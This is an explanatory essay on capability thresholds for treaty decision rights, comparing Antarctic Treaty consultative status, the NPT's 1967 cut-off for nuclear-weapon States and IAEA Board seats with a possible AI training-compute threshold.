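# Capability thresholds for treaty membership: from Antarctic consultative status to AI training compute

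## Joining a treaty and having a say in it

A state that joins a treaty accepts its obligations, and in many international organisations it also gains a vote. Some regimes separate the two. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) has 58 Parties, but only 29 take part in decisions (Ferrada, *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*). The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* has about 190 Parties, but no amendment can pass without the votes of all five nuclear-weapon States, which the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* lists as the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, every member sits in the General Conference but only 35 sit on the Board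 of Governors, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026) from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

Capability helps decide who belongs to the smaller group in all of these regimes. The relevant capability is scientific research in Antarctica for the Antarctic Treaty, a nuclear explosion for the NPT, and advanced nuclear technology for the IAEA Board. Such a rule is a capability threshold. Researchers have also proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), where the threshold could be the ability to train the largest AI models. No AI treaty in force contains such a rule.

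### What a Party gets

A state usually joins a treaty by signing and then ratifying it, which means confirming its consent through its own constitutional procedures. A state that did not sign can often accede later, with the same legal effect. Either way, it becomes a Party. A Party has accepted the treaty's obligations but does not necessarily have a say in decisions made under it.

Joining a treaty can be easy even where gaining a say in its decisions is not. Any member of the United Nations may accede to *The Antarctic Treaty*, and the NPT is open to all states. Joining the IAEA is a little harder, because its existing members must approve each new member.

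A decision right is a legal power to vote on, block or adopt decisions under a treaty. Its strength depends on the voting rule. The Antarctic Treaty's decision-making states, called Consultative Parties, act by consensus, which in practice means that none of them formally objects. Ferrada says this gives each of them a de facto veto. In the IAEA's General Conference, each member has one vote and most questions need only a simple majority, so no single state can block a decision on those questions.

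Joining therefore gives a state more say in some regimes than in others. An ordinary Party to the Antarctic regime has no vote on the measures that the Consultative Parties adopt. An IAEA member without a Board seat helps to elect part of the Board and votes on the budget and on amendments to the Statute, the agency's founding treaty. But it has no vote in the Board's own decisions, and the Board carries out the agency's functions.

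Some thresholds confer a special legal status, with or without a vote. The NPT, for example, bars non-nuclear-weapon States from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. It does not bar nuclear-weapon States from doing so, though they must not transfer the weapons to others. Their status also gives them power over amendments.

### Capability thresholds and rules that resemble them

A capability threshold is a rule that gives a state decision rights or special status because of what the state can do, or has done, in the field the treaty governs. Three other kinds of rule are easy to confuse with capability thresholds.

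Some organisations admit states for their conduct or their values. Before the IAEA admits a new member, the Board and the General Conference must consider whether the state is able and willing to act on the principles of the UN Charter. This is a test of conduct, which a state with no nuclear industry can pass. The IAEA also reserves some Board seats for technically advanced members, and the clause on those seats refers to technology and contains no condition about conduct. In June 2026 the Board chose the states that would hold these seats in 2026–27. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called it unacceptable that Russia, which holds one of them, continued to violate the sovereignty and territorial integrity of another member, but acknowledged that the decision rested on the IAEA Statute.

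Voting power can also depend on financial contributions. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, each member has a quota that fixes how much it must pay in. According to the IMF, the quota also largely determines the member's voting power, although every member gets an equal share of "basic votes". The IMF (2023) describes the quota as broadly reflecting a member's relative position in the world economy. This somewhat resembles a capability test, because economic size is a kind of capability. But votes increase gradually with the quota, so a country with a small quota still has a few votes, whereas a state that falls short of a capability threshold gets none of the rights that depend on meeting it.

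The third rule, the regulatory threshold, is the one most likely to cause confusion in discussions of AI. It is an amount of computation above which an AI model or its developer has legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models through mid-2025 that it estimates were at or above that level. A company that crosses the threshold takes on duties, but no government gains a vote. An AI treaty could use the same number as a capability threshold, but the incentives would be reversed. A company may prefer to stay below a threshold that brings duties, while a government would want to show that it had crossed one that brings votes.

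### Five questions for comparing the rules

Rules from Antarctica, nuclear arms control and AI use very different words. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What does the rule measure? It may be an activity, such as sending expeditions, or a single achievement, such as a test explosion. It may also be a stock of equipment or a general level of technology. Some of these are easy to count once somebody has the data. A phrase such as "advanced technology" leaves open what to count in the first place.

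2. Is the standard absolute, relative or tied to a date? Under an absolute standard, any number of states can qualify by reaching a set level. A relative standard compares states with one another, so a state can lose its place without getting any worse. A date admits only those that acted in time. An AI treaty could, hypothetically, give votes to every state with a training run above 10^26 operations, to the ten states with the most computing power, or to the states that had completed such a run before 1 January 2027. All three rules reward much the same ability, and they could produce very different groups.

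3. Who judges whether a state has met the standard? The judges may be the states that already hold the status, all the Parties together, or an outside body. For the IAEA's technology seats it is the outgoing Board, as Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, explains, while the General Conference elects the other Board members. With a well-documented historical event there may be almost nothing left to judge.

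4. Can the status lapse? A rule may require a state to keep up the activity that qualified it, or to face a fresh selection every year. A status that rests on a past event is more durable, because a state cannot undo having done something. There is also a difference between a status that ends automatically and one that other states must vote to remove.

5. What does the status confer? A vote, a veto, control over amendments and exemption from a prohibition are all possible. So are practical powers. Consultative Parties may appoint observers with access to every station in Antarctica at any time, a right that *The Antarctic Treaty* does not extend to its other Parties.

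If the states that already hold a status also judge new applicants, and only they can amend the rule, their early start may become a lasting advantage. This is called entrenchment. It can arise when these states control later entry, the measure of capability, the means of qualifying (such as the equipment a newcomer would need) or amendment of the rule.

### Activity tests, cut-off dates and ranked seats

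Capability thresholds come in three main types, which differ mostly in how they treat a state that develops the capability late. An activity test stays open to any state that does enough of the activity. A cut-off date excludes every later entrant, however capable. A ranked seat goes to the states that the judges consider most advanced or most important. For comparison, a list of named states creates a privileged group without any test.

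| Type of rule | How a state qualifies | Can a later entrant qualify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity test | It does enough of something | Yes | Antarctic Treaty: "substantial scientific research activity" |
| Cut-off date | It did something before a fixed day | No | NPT: a nuclear explosion before 1 January 1967 |
| Ranked seat | It stands high enough relative to others | Yes, by overtaking others | IAEA Board: seats for the "most advanced" members |
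| List of named states | The text names it | Only if the text or another rule allows it | Antarctic Treaty: the twelve states in the preamble |

A nuclear-weapon State, with a capital S, is a legal category under the NPT, and a country can possess nuclear weapons without belonging to it. The ranked seats on the IAEA Board are called designated seats, and the outgoing Board chooses which countries fill them.

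A single treaty can combine several types. The twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty are Consultative Parties because the text names them, and Ferrada counts another 17 that acceded later and gained the status through research. The drafters of an AI agreement could likewise name its deciding members. They might well choose them for their technical strength, but the list would reflect the drafters' judgement and give an outsider no standard to meet.

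### Training compute in plain terms

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists largely of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. In the first stage, a computer runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) describes the arithmetic as surprisingly simple, consisting of an enormous number of additions and multiplications. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

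Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of work, while the similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a speed. The totals are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

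OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 with about 1.8 × 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25. GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, took almost 10^27 by Bhatia's figures, more than fifty million times as much as the first model. Not every leading model is that large. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a record-setting run is one twenty-fifth the size of the record two years later.

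Developers train models on AI chips, processors that carry out many of these operations at once. The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the length of the run and the share of full speed that the chips achieve. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand chips would take about 12 days at full speed, and somewhat longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

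Chips differ in power, so analysts often measure computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. One million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4.

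That capacity differs from training compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and development, which includes training, and running finished models for users (inference). A treaty that counted chips would therefore measure something different from one that counted the operations in the largest training run. Neither would directly measure how capable the resulting models are.

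A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable or close to it. Epoch AI tracks five that it counts among the world's top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. All of them are companies or parts of companies, whereas the Parties to a treaty are states. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

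A capability threshold based on compute would therefore need an attribution rule to decide which state a company's chips, training runs or models count towards. A company based in one country might train a model in a data centre in a second, on chips owned by a firm from a third. The treaty could credit the run to any of the three states or divide it among them, and a state's vote might depend on the choice.

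## Antarctica: decision rights earned by scientific activity

The Antarctic Treaty reserves the area south of 60° south latitude for peaceful purposes, protects freedom of research there and leaves the territorial claims of seven states unsettled. The Parties meet about once a year at the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, where the Consultative Parties adopt measures on matters such as protected areas and tourism. States have been qualifying for consultative status through research since 1977, and several have tried and failed, so there is a long record of how an activity test works.

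### The wording of Article IX(2)

The twelve original signatories never had to pass the scientific activity test, and their seats at the meetings are permanent whether or not they carry out any research (Pannatier, 1994, *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty*). *Achieving Consultative Party Status*, a 2017 editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, explains that they chose this arrangement because they had already shown a serious interest in the continent when most of the world had not, and assumed they were best able to manage it.

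Under Article IX(2) of *The Antarctic Treaty*, a state that joins later by accession may send representatives to the meetings "during such time as" it demonstrates its interest in Antarctica "by conducting substantial scientific research activity there". The clause gives "the establishment of a scientific station or the despatch of a scientific expedition" as examples.

Almost every phrase in the clause leaves room for argument. It sets no number for "substantial". "There" seems to require work in Antarctica, not just about it, which matters for countries whose scientists rely on satellite data or on other countries' bases. "Such as" makes the station and the expedition examples, so a state could in principle qualify with neither. "During such time as" ties the status to continuing research. The clause also does not specify who judges whether a state has done enough.

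The Consultative Parties kept all other Parties out of the meetings until 1983, when they began to invite them. They made the invitation permanent in 1985. These non-Consultative Parties now attend the meetings but take no part in decisions.

### Entitlement or admission

A state that meets the condition "shall be entitled" to send representatives. On a literal reading, which Pannatier traces to several earlier scholars, the research itself creates the right, so a state that had built a station could claim its seat at the next meeting without anyone's consent. Pannatier rejects this reading, mainly because it is unrealistic to expect the existing members to let others in without agreeing to it, which is an argument about power more than about the text. He also quotes the international lawyer Arthur Watts, who thought that a state could hardly assess its own research, decide in its own favour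 and turn up, but that an admission procedure might take away a right the treaty had already conferred.

The Consultative Parties had to settle the matter in 1977, when Poland became the first acceding state to seek the status. *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* (Shibata, 2024) describes a disagreement between Britain, which spoke of "admission", and the United States, which preferred "acknowledgement". The American term was adopted, so the Parties formally acknowledge that a state has met the requirements of Article IX(2) rather than grant it the status. But all of them must agree to the acknowledgement, which gave the supporters of discretion most of what they wanted. *Antarctic Science*'s editorial even calls the outcome a victory for the discretionary side.

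The choice of word has had little practical effect. Pannatier notes that a state's status has always dated from the day the other members accepted its application. If they were merely confirming a fact, it should date from the day the state opened its station or sent its expedition. He also cites another scholar, Bos, who thought it "highly doubtful" that the procedure complied with the treaty.

The members wanted control over admission because each newcomer gains a veto over future measures, and a state that admitted itself would have taken that power without their agreement. An applicant that thinks its refusal unlawful has no easy remedy, because Article XI allows the International Court of Justice to hear a dispute about the treaty only if all the parties to the dispute consent.

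### An application, step by step

To become a Consultative Party, a state must first accede to the Antarctic Treaty. Under Article 22(4) of the Protocol on Environmental Protection, which the Parties adopted in 1991 and which has been in force since 1998, it must also be bound by the Protocol. The Protocol bans mining in Antarctica and requires states to assess the environmental effects of their activities there. The requirement to be bound by the Protocol is easy to check because it depends only on whether a state has ratified it.

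The applicant then notifies the United States, the depositary (keeper of the treaty's official documents), that it considers itself entitled to consultative status, and attaches evidence of its research. Guidelines from 1987 call for a full description of past scientific work, including publications; current and planned programmes; and the institutions that plan and run them. At the Consultative Parties' request, applicants have also declared that they will approve the measures adopted at earlier meetings. The Consultative Parties have based this request on Article X, which requires every Party to try to ensure that nobody acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles.

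The United States circulates the file, and the Consultative Parties discuss it at their next regular meeting. They originally called a special meeting for each round of applications. Decision 2 (2017) and its annexed guidelines set out the current procedure. The Consultative Parties had turned down Venezuela in 2016, and several of them then asked for clearer criteria. Shibata associates the 2017 decision with a greater emphasis on scientific output, such as peer-reviewed papers, and asks whether this departs from the treaty's emphasis on research in Antarctica.

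The last step is consensus, so a single formal objection stops an application, however strong it is. According to Ferrada, the Consultative Parties now also seem to look for signs of credibility that are not legal requirements. These include a stable national programme, the means to transport and house researchers, and participation in the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research (SCAR), which coordinates research internationally. SCAR could in theory judge the quality of an applicant's science independently, but the editorial in *Antarctic Science* reports that SCAR refused every request to do so because it considered the task too political.

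### From twelve decision-makers to 29

| Year | States recognised | Consultative Parties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | The twelve original signatories | 12 |
| 1977 | Poland | 13 |
| 1981 | West Germany | 14 |
| 1983 | Brazil, India | 16 |
| 1985 | China, Uruguay | 18 |
| 1987 | East Germany, Italy | 20 |
| 1988 | Spain, Sweden | 22 |
| 1989 | Finland, Peru, South Korea | 25 |
| 1990 | Ecuador, the Netherlands | 26, after German unification |
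| 1998 | Bulgaria | 27 |
| 2004 | Ukraine | 28 |
| 2014 | Czech Republic | 29 |

More than half of the growth in the number of consultative parties came between 1983 and 1990. Pannatier gives the dates on which states gained consultative status up to 1990, and Discover France's *The Antarctic Treaty Parties* gives Bulgaria's.

For most of this period, a country usually needed a permanent station to gain consultative status. Poland had one when it applied, and the Consultative Parties did not accept participation in joint expeditions as enough. A station is expensive, which makes it a credible sign of commitment but also a serious obstacle for a poor country. In 1989 the Consultative Parties could not agree that Ecuador's research met the standard. In March 1990 an Ecuadorian expedition set up a station on Greenwich Island, and in November the Consultative Parties accepted the application.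 Ecuador's research cannot have changed very much in those months, so the station probably made the difference.

The members also relaxed the requirement when it suited them. Brazil and India had no stations when the Consultative Parties accepted them in 1983, the year the United Nations General Assembly began debating whether the regime was too exclusive. Pannatier sees the decision as an answer to that criticism. He also notes that Argentina and Chile supported Uruguay, Peru and Ecuador, which all had modest research programmes. He judges that the first two applicants did much more research than later ones such as Brazil, India, China, Uruguay and Ecuador. If he is right, the threshold fell during the 1980s for political reasons.

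The station requirement was meant to reward science, but it also encouraged states to put up buildings. Applicants built where access was easiest, especially in the South Shetland Islands near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, and the area became crowded. Ice-free ground on the coast is scarce, and penguins and seals need it as well.

In 1990, a year after being refused, the Netherlands gained consultative status without a station or any plan to build one. Its scientists worked with other countries' expeditions, and it intended to rent part of Poland's Arctowski station. Ukraine later took over a British base and became the 28th Consultative Party in 2004, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Ukraine comes to the Party*. A state can therefore qualify without building a station, although Canada's experience suggests that some members still hold the lack of one against an applicant.

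### Measuring research instead of buildings

A station shows that a country can support people in Antarctica, but it may not show that the country does substantial research there. Gray and Hughes (2016) examined this question in *Demonstration of "substantial research activity" to acquire consultative status*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 13,701 papers from 2011 to 2015 with Antarctic terms in the title, abstract or keywords. The sample covered all 53 Parties at the time and ten other countries. A paper with authors from several countries counted once for each of them.

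Gray and Hughes first compared each country's papers with the number of beds at its stations. Over the five years, the average was just under seven papers per bed, with a range of 0.29 to 41.3. The Netherlands had the highest ratio because its researchers used British facilities. Argentina, Chile and Russia published far less per bed than other countries with large programmes. Argentina and Chile maintain civilian communities in Antarctica with many residents who are not scientists, and all three countries run many stations. Among small programmes, Gray and Hughes saw no obvious relationship between beds and papers. The comparison leaves out beds on ships, so it overstates papers per bed for countries that do much of their work at sea. Even so, the range is wide enough to make a station a poor measure of research.

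Gray and Hughes then tried three direct measures. Citations per paper did not separate the Consultative Parties from other countries, but the number of papers did, and so did "national focus", the share of a country's scientific papers that concern Antarctica. National focus is fairer to small countries than the number of papers, because a small scientific community can still devote a large part of its effort to the continent.

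On these two measures, some countries without a vote were similar to countries with one. The median Consultative Party had published 397 papers, with a national focus of 0.181%. Among the countries without a vote, Canada had published 713 papers and Denmark had a focus of 0.185%. The Czech Republic, the most recent state to gain consultative status, had 153 papers and a focus of 0.149%. Canada, Denmark and Switzerland had each published more papers than the Czech Republic, with a similar or higher focus. Taiwan, Mexico, Ireland and Israel, which were not Parties to the treaty, had each published at least 40 papers, more than some Consultative Parties.

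These figures are good evidence that Canada met the same standard as earlier applicants, but they do not quite settle whether it met the standard in the treaty. A paper counts for Canada if one of its authors works at a Canadian institution, even if another government paid for the expedition and ran the base. A government that reads the treaty's word "there" strictly can therefore object without disputing the figures.

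*Attainment of consultative status by parties to the Antarctic Treaty* (Hughes, Gray and Ager, 2024), written after a run of failed applications, compared the recent academic output of the five newest Consultative Parties with that of the ten non-Consultative Parties most engaged in Antarctic affairs. It also examined those ten parties' membership of bodies such as SCAR and their participation in the treaty's meetings. It found that the very low output that had been enough for consultative status more than 20 years earlier no longer seemed to be. States admitted with such low output now help decide whether new applicants meet the higher standard.

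A benchmark based on the current members would also change over time. Umeå University reports that China's Antarctic publications have nearly tripled since 2017, while those of several traditionally strong countries have declined. An applicant aiming for the median would have to guess what the median would be in a few years.

### The refusals since 2014

No state has become a Consultative Party since the Czech Republic in 2014. Venezuela, Belarus and Canada have each applied more than once without success, a failure rate that Hughes and colleagues call unprecedented. Before 2014, the best-known refusals were of Ecuador and the Netherlands, which were both admitted about a year later.

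Venezuela presented its research at the 2016 meeting in Santiago. It had some support, but the Consultative Parties recommended that it do more work before applying again. Diplomatic Courier attributes Venezuela's repeated failures largely to South American governments' concerns about its domestic politics, and considers that Venezuela has effectively given up.

Belarus applied for consultative status in 2019 and Canada in 2021. The pandemic delayed the Belarusian request, and then Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with Belarus's support. Ukraine is a Consultative Party and can block any application. Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research in Antarctica. Ferrada describes how opposition to one application made opposition to the other more likely, although the two countries' scientific records had little to do with each other. The war also affected the treaty system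 directly. The Wilson Center's *Antarctic Diplomacy in a BRICS+ World* reports that a Russian missile destroyed Ukraine's Antarctic offices in October 2022 and that some delegations walked out of part of the 2023 meeting.

Shibata quotes the final report of the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, in which many Consultative Parties stated that they saw no prospect of agreement on Belarus "under current political circumstances". Others criticised the quality of Belarusian science and the narrowness of its programme. In Canada's case, some members acknowledged its support for science but pointed to the small number of national operations it had reported through the treaty's information exchange system, an objection consistent with the strict reading of "there".

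Shibata's main concern is the legal basis of the political objection. Ukraine and some European states had appealed to the UN Charter and to Article X. Their argument would be roughly that the treaty exists to keep Antarctica peaceful and to further the purposes of the Charter, that a state helping an aggressor violates those purposes even if it does so far from Antarctica, and that Article X obliges the Parties to resist conduct contrary to the treaty's principles. Shibata calls this reasoning "extremely tenuous". If the members accepted it, they could turn away any future applicant accused of violating the Charter, including by abusing human rights. They would also be holding newcomers to a test of conduct that existing members, including Russia, don't have to pass to keep their seats.

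In his view, Ukraine may not have to accept Belarus, because the law of state responsibility may allow a victim of aggression to stop performing treaty obligations owed to a state that assists the aggressor. He would prefer the members to limit the precedent to cases where one Consultative Party attacks another and the applicant actively helps, which would preserve the scientific test for all other applicants.

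The 2025 meeting in Milan ended without agreement on either country, as the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communique* (2025) records.

### Hiroshima, May 2026

The next meeting took place in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May 2026, with all 29 Consultative Parties and 15 non-Consultative Parties present. Canada and Belarus renewed their applications for consultative status, and Türkiye and Colombia also sought it, but none of the four succeeded.

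The stated objections differed. Russia again questioned whether Canada had done enough research, given that it had no Antarctic infrastructure of its own and no fully developed national programme. Other members found Belarus's scientific work hard to see or obtain, and raised concerns about the geographical focus of its research and its limited cooperation with countries other than Russia. Türkiye had strong support but no consensus, although the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Türkiye seemed to come close to it in negotiations behind the scenes. Colombia's request was delayed by a procedural problem over its place on the agenda, and the Consultative Parties will consider it at the next meeting.

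Japan, as host, tried to keep the applications separate and asked members to judge each on its merits. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) affirms that they did so and encourages the three unsuccessful applicants to keep trying. Ferrada reports that the formal discussion dealt mainly with science and that the war was not officially part of it. The war still affected the meeting. Ukraine supported Canada and Türkiye and asked the meeting to postpone the Belarusian application, according to The Odessa Journal. Its delegation also demanded the release of a Ukrainian scientist held by Russia, as The Strategist reports. Many delegations had instructions to limit or avoid contact with the Russians, which makes compromise harder to reach.

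It is unclear how much the scientific objections mattered. The objection to Canada has some basis in the text, but the Netherlands succeeded in 1990 without a station, and Canada's publication record is stronger than those of several members. Belarus might have struggled on science alone. Türkiye may be the most revealing case, because it failed despite having no direct part in the dispute between Belarus and Canada. Consensus could also produce deadlock where no seat was at stake. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) reports that China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins at the same meeting, although an overwhelming majority supported it.

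Outsiders could read the reasons sooner than usual. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, reports that the treaty's secretariat published the minutes less than a month after the meeting, possibly a record. The final report of the Kochi meeting was still not public three months after that meeting. The applications are due to come up again in Incheon, South Korea, in May 2027. Japan's environment ministry confirms in its *Overview and key outcomes of the 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM48)* that the members will continue to consider them on scientific criteria.

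### Whether the status can lapse

Under Article IX(2), an acceding state keeps its rights only while it continues to do substantial research. No state appears to have lost them for inactivity. East Germany left the list in 1990 only because it ceased to exist as a separate state. All the other Consultative Parties on Pannatier's list reappear in the final report of the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (2019), with Russia in place of the Soviet Union. There were still 29 Consultative Parties in 2026.

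Gray and Hughes find this unsurprising because the treaty contains no mechanism for reviewing an existing member's research, and the Consultative Parties have never agreed on one. Because they decide by consensus, a member whose research had dwindled would have to agree to any finding against itself. Some Consultative Parties scored low on both number of papers and national focus in 2011–15 and faced no consequences. The seventeen that acceded must in theory keep meeting the test, but in practice each has to meet it only once.

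The Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (1980), a sister agreement to the Antarctic Treaty, has a similar test with a broader definition of activity. It set up a commission that regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean, and a state that accedes to the convention may sit on the commission while it engages in research or harvesting. A country can therefore gain a say over catches by fishing alone. The convention also admits regional economic integration organisations such as the European Union, whereas the Antarctic Treaty is open only to states, as *Non-State Actors, Non-Consultative Parties and their Participation* points out.

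### Malaysia's campaign at the United Nations

The most sustained criticism of the system came from states that had not joined it. In 1983 the UN General Assembly put the "Question of Antarctica" on its agenda, and it then debated the question every year for the next decade. Malaysia was a leading critic, along with other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War blocs. They argued that Antarctica was part of the common heritage of mankind and that a few self-selected states had no mandate to govern it.

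Malaysia's ambassador, Zain-Azraai, complained that the system was "exclusive" because only the Consultative Parties took decisions, "total" because they claimed the right to regulate every activity on the continent, and "unaccountable" because no other body could review or even discuss their decisions. Some critics wanted wider representation at the meetings, while others wanted to replace the treaty with a universal regime like the one for the deep seabed in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea.

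Defenders of the treaty replied that it was open to any UN member, and that the states which had joined already represented most of the world's population. The French lawyer René-Jean Dupuy had already observed in 1960 that a state's place in the treaty's hierarchy depended on how much research it carried out. Any country could therefore rise by doing more research. Pannatier, who considers most of the criticism unjustified, adds that people with direct experience of Antarctica should make the decisions about it, and that the Consultative Parties had managed the continent in the interest of mankind for more than 30 years.

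The appeal to experience is most convincing for decisions such as coordinating expeditions or choosing sites for stations, where knowledge of polar research is plainly useful. But the meetings increasingly dealt with environmental protection, and Lucius Caflisch asked why some states should be "more equal than others" on that subject. The claim that the system is open depends on whether states can gain a vote in practice. It was easier to defend in 1990, after a decade of admissions, than in 2026, after twelve years without one. Hughes and colleagues warn that the system's legitimacy may be questioned if states conclude that they have no effective way to gain a voice.

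In the 1980s the Consultative Parties responded with partial concessions. They let non-Consultative Parties attend their meetings and accepted Brazil and India as Consultative Parties, but they kept the research requirement and continued to decide who had met it. In 1994 Pannatier described the debate in New York as "slowly dying".

Malaysia acceded to the Antarctic Treaty on 31 October 2011 and became the 49th Party, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Evolution of the Antarctic Treaty System*. It could first join the discussions at the 2012 meeting in Hobart. Shibata's August 2024 list still shows it among the Parties without a vote.

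## The nuclear treaty: a class closed by date

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, divides its Parties into nuclear-weapon States and non-nuclear-weapon States according to whether each had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A state that missed that date cannot qualify later, whereas Canada can strengthen its Antarctic programme and apply for consultative status again in 2027.

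### Article IX(3) and the hard cases

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon State in one sentence of Article IX(3), a paragraph that otherwise deals with entry into force. In the text printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a nuclear-weapon State is one that has "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. No committee has to judge applications, because the dates of the first tests are well known.

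South Africa fails two parts of the definition. Its government secretly completed six nuclear devices, but no South African test has been confirmed. It dismantled the devices, joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon State in July 1991 and admitted the programme two years later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. South Africa also built the devices in the 1970s and 1980s, after the treaty's cutoff date, so testing one would not have qualified it.

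India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, more than seven years too late to qualify. India called the test peaceful, but that makes no difference because the definition covers any nuclear explosive device. Pakistan first tested in 1998. Both countries could join only as non-nuclear-weapon States, which, as the Arms Control Association points out, would require them to dismantle their weapons.

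Israel came closest to qualifying. It secretly acquired the ability to build a nuclear device in about 1967, but it has never declared a weapon and has no acknowledged test. Even a device finished in 1966 would not have qualified without an explosion. Israel also had a reason to avoid the publicity of a test, because it wanted to leave open whether it posed a nuclear threat. In June 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told an American official that it would be a mistake to make clear to the Arab states that they faced no Israeli nuclear threat.

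France first tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, so both met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon State from the beginning, but neither joined until 1992. China called the treaty discriminatory, while France refused to sign but promised to behave as though it had. During the treaty's first 22 years in force, neither country had any obligations under the NPT or any say in amending it, because the relevant articles apply only to nuclear-weapon States that are Parties.

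Article IX(3) does not specify which successor state could count the Soviet tests as its own after the Soviet Union broke up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had all hosted nuclear weapons as Soviet republics, and one of the Soviet test sites was in Kazakhstan. Only Russia kept the Soviet Union's status as a nuclear-weapon State. The other three agreed in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon States, and Ukraine joined last, in December 1994.

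North Korea joined in 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon State, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. It gave one day's notice instead of the required three months, arguing that the rest of the period had already run before it suspended an earlier withdrawal in 1993. Whether it is still a Party is legally unsettled, but in either case it is not a nuclear-weapon State under the treaty.

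### Why the drafters used a date

The definition first appeared in the draft treaty of 24 August 1967, which the United States and the Soviet Union submitted as co-chairs of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, explains the reason for the cutoff date from the viewpoint of a Soviet diplomat who had worked on nuclear negotiations since the 1950s. Without a cutoff, a state that built a nuclear weapon after the treaty took effect could have joined the category of nuclear powers.

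If possession alone defined the class, a non-nuclear-weapon State could break its promise not to build a bomb, then claim after its first test that it was now a nuclear-weapon State and no longer bound by the promise. That would undermine the whole treaty. With a fixed date, a state that breaks the promise remains bound by it.

The United States gave other governments much the same explanation. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) said the definition was meant to prevent an increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. It justified the date of 1 January 1967 by citing a resolution of late 1966, in which the UN General Assembly had urged all states to do nothing that would encourage proliferation during the negotiations. A country that tested after that appeal could therefore not claim it had not been warned.

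The cutoff date was almost eight months past when the draft appeared. A future date would have given countries close to a bomb a deadline to beat. The date also covered all five countries that had tested by then, including the two that were not going to sign. The sentence setting the date went into the final treaty unchanged.

### What the status confers

| Subject | Nuclear-weapon States | Non-nuclear-weapon States |
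|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May not transfer them or help a non-nuclear-weapon State to acquire them (Article I) | May not receive, make or otherwise acquire them (Article II) |
| Inspections | No duty to accept them | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities (Article III) |
| Amendments | Each Party in the class can block them | A Party can block them only if it sits on the IAEA Board (Article VIII) |
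| Review conferences | Take part | Take part |
| The 1995 decision on extension | One vote each | One vote each |

The two classes differ mainly in their obligations, since only the non-nuclear states have given up nuclear weapons. Article VI obliges both classes to negotiate on disarmament. The rule on inspections also caused resentment. In 1968 Japanese diplomats complained to the United States that only the non-nuclear states had to accept safeguards.

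The status also carries a veto over amendments. Any Party may propose one, and a third of the Parties can require a conference to discuss it. An amendment needs a majority of all the Parties, and that majority must include every nuclear-weapon State in the treaty and every other Party that is on the IAEA Board when the proposal circulates. The same states must then ratify it. It binds only the countries that have ratified it, a rule the co-chairs accepted at Romania's suggestion.

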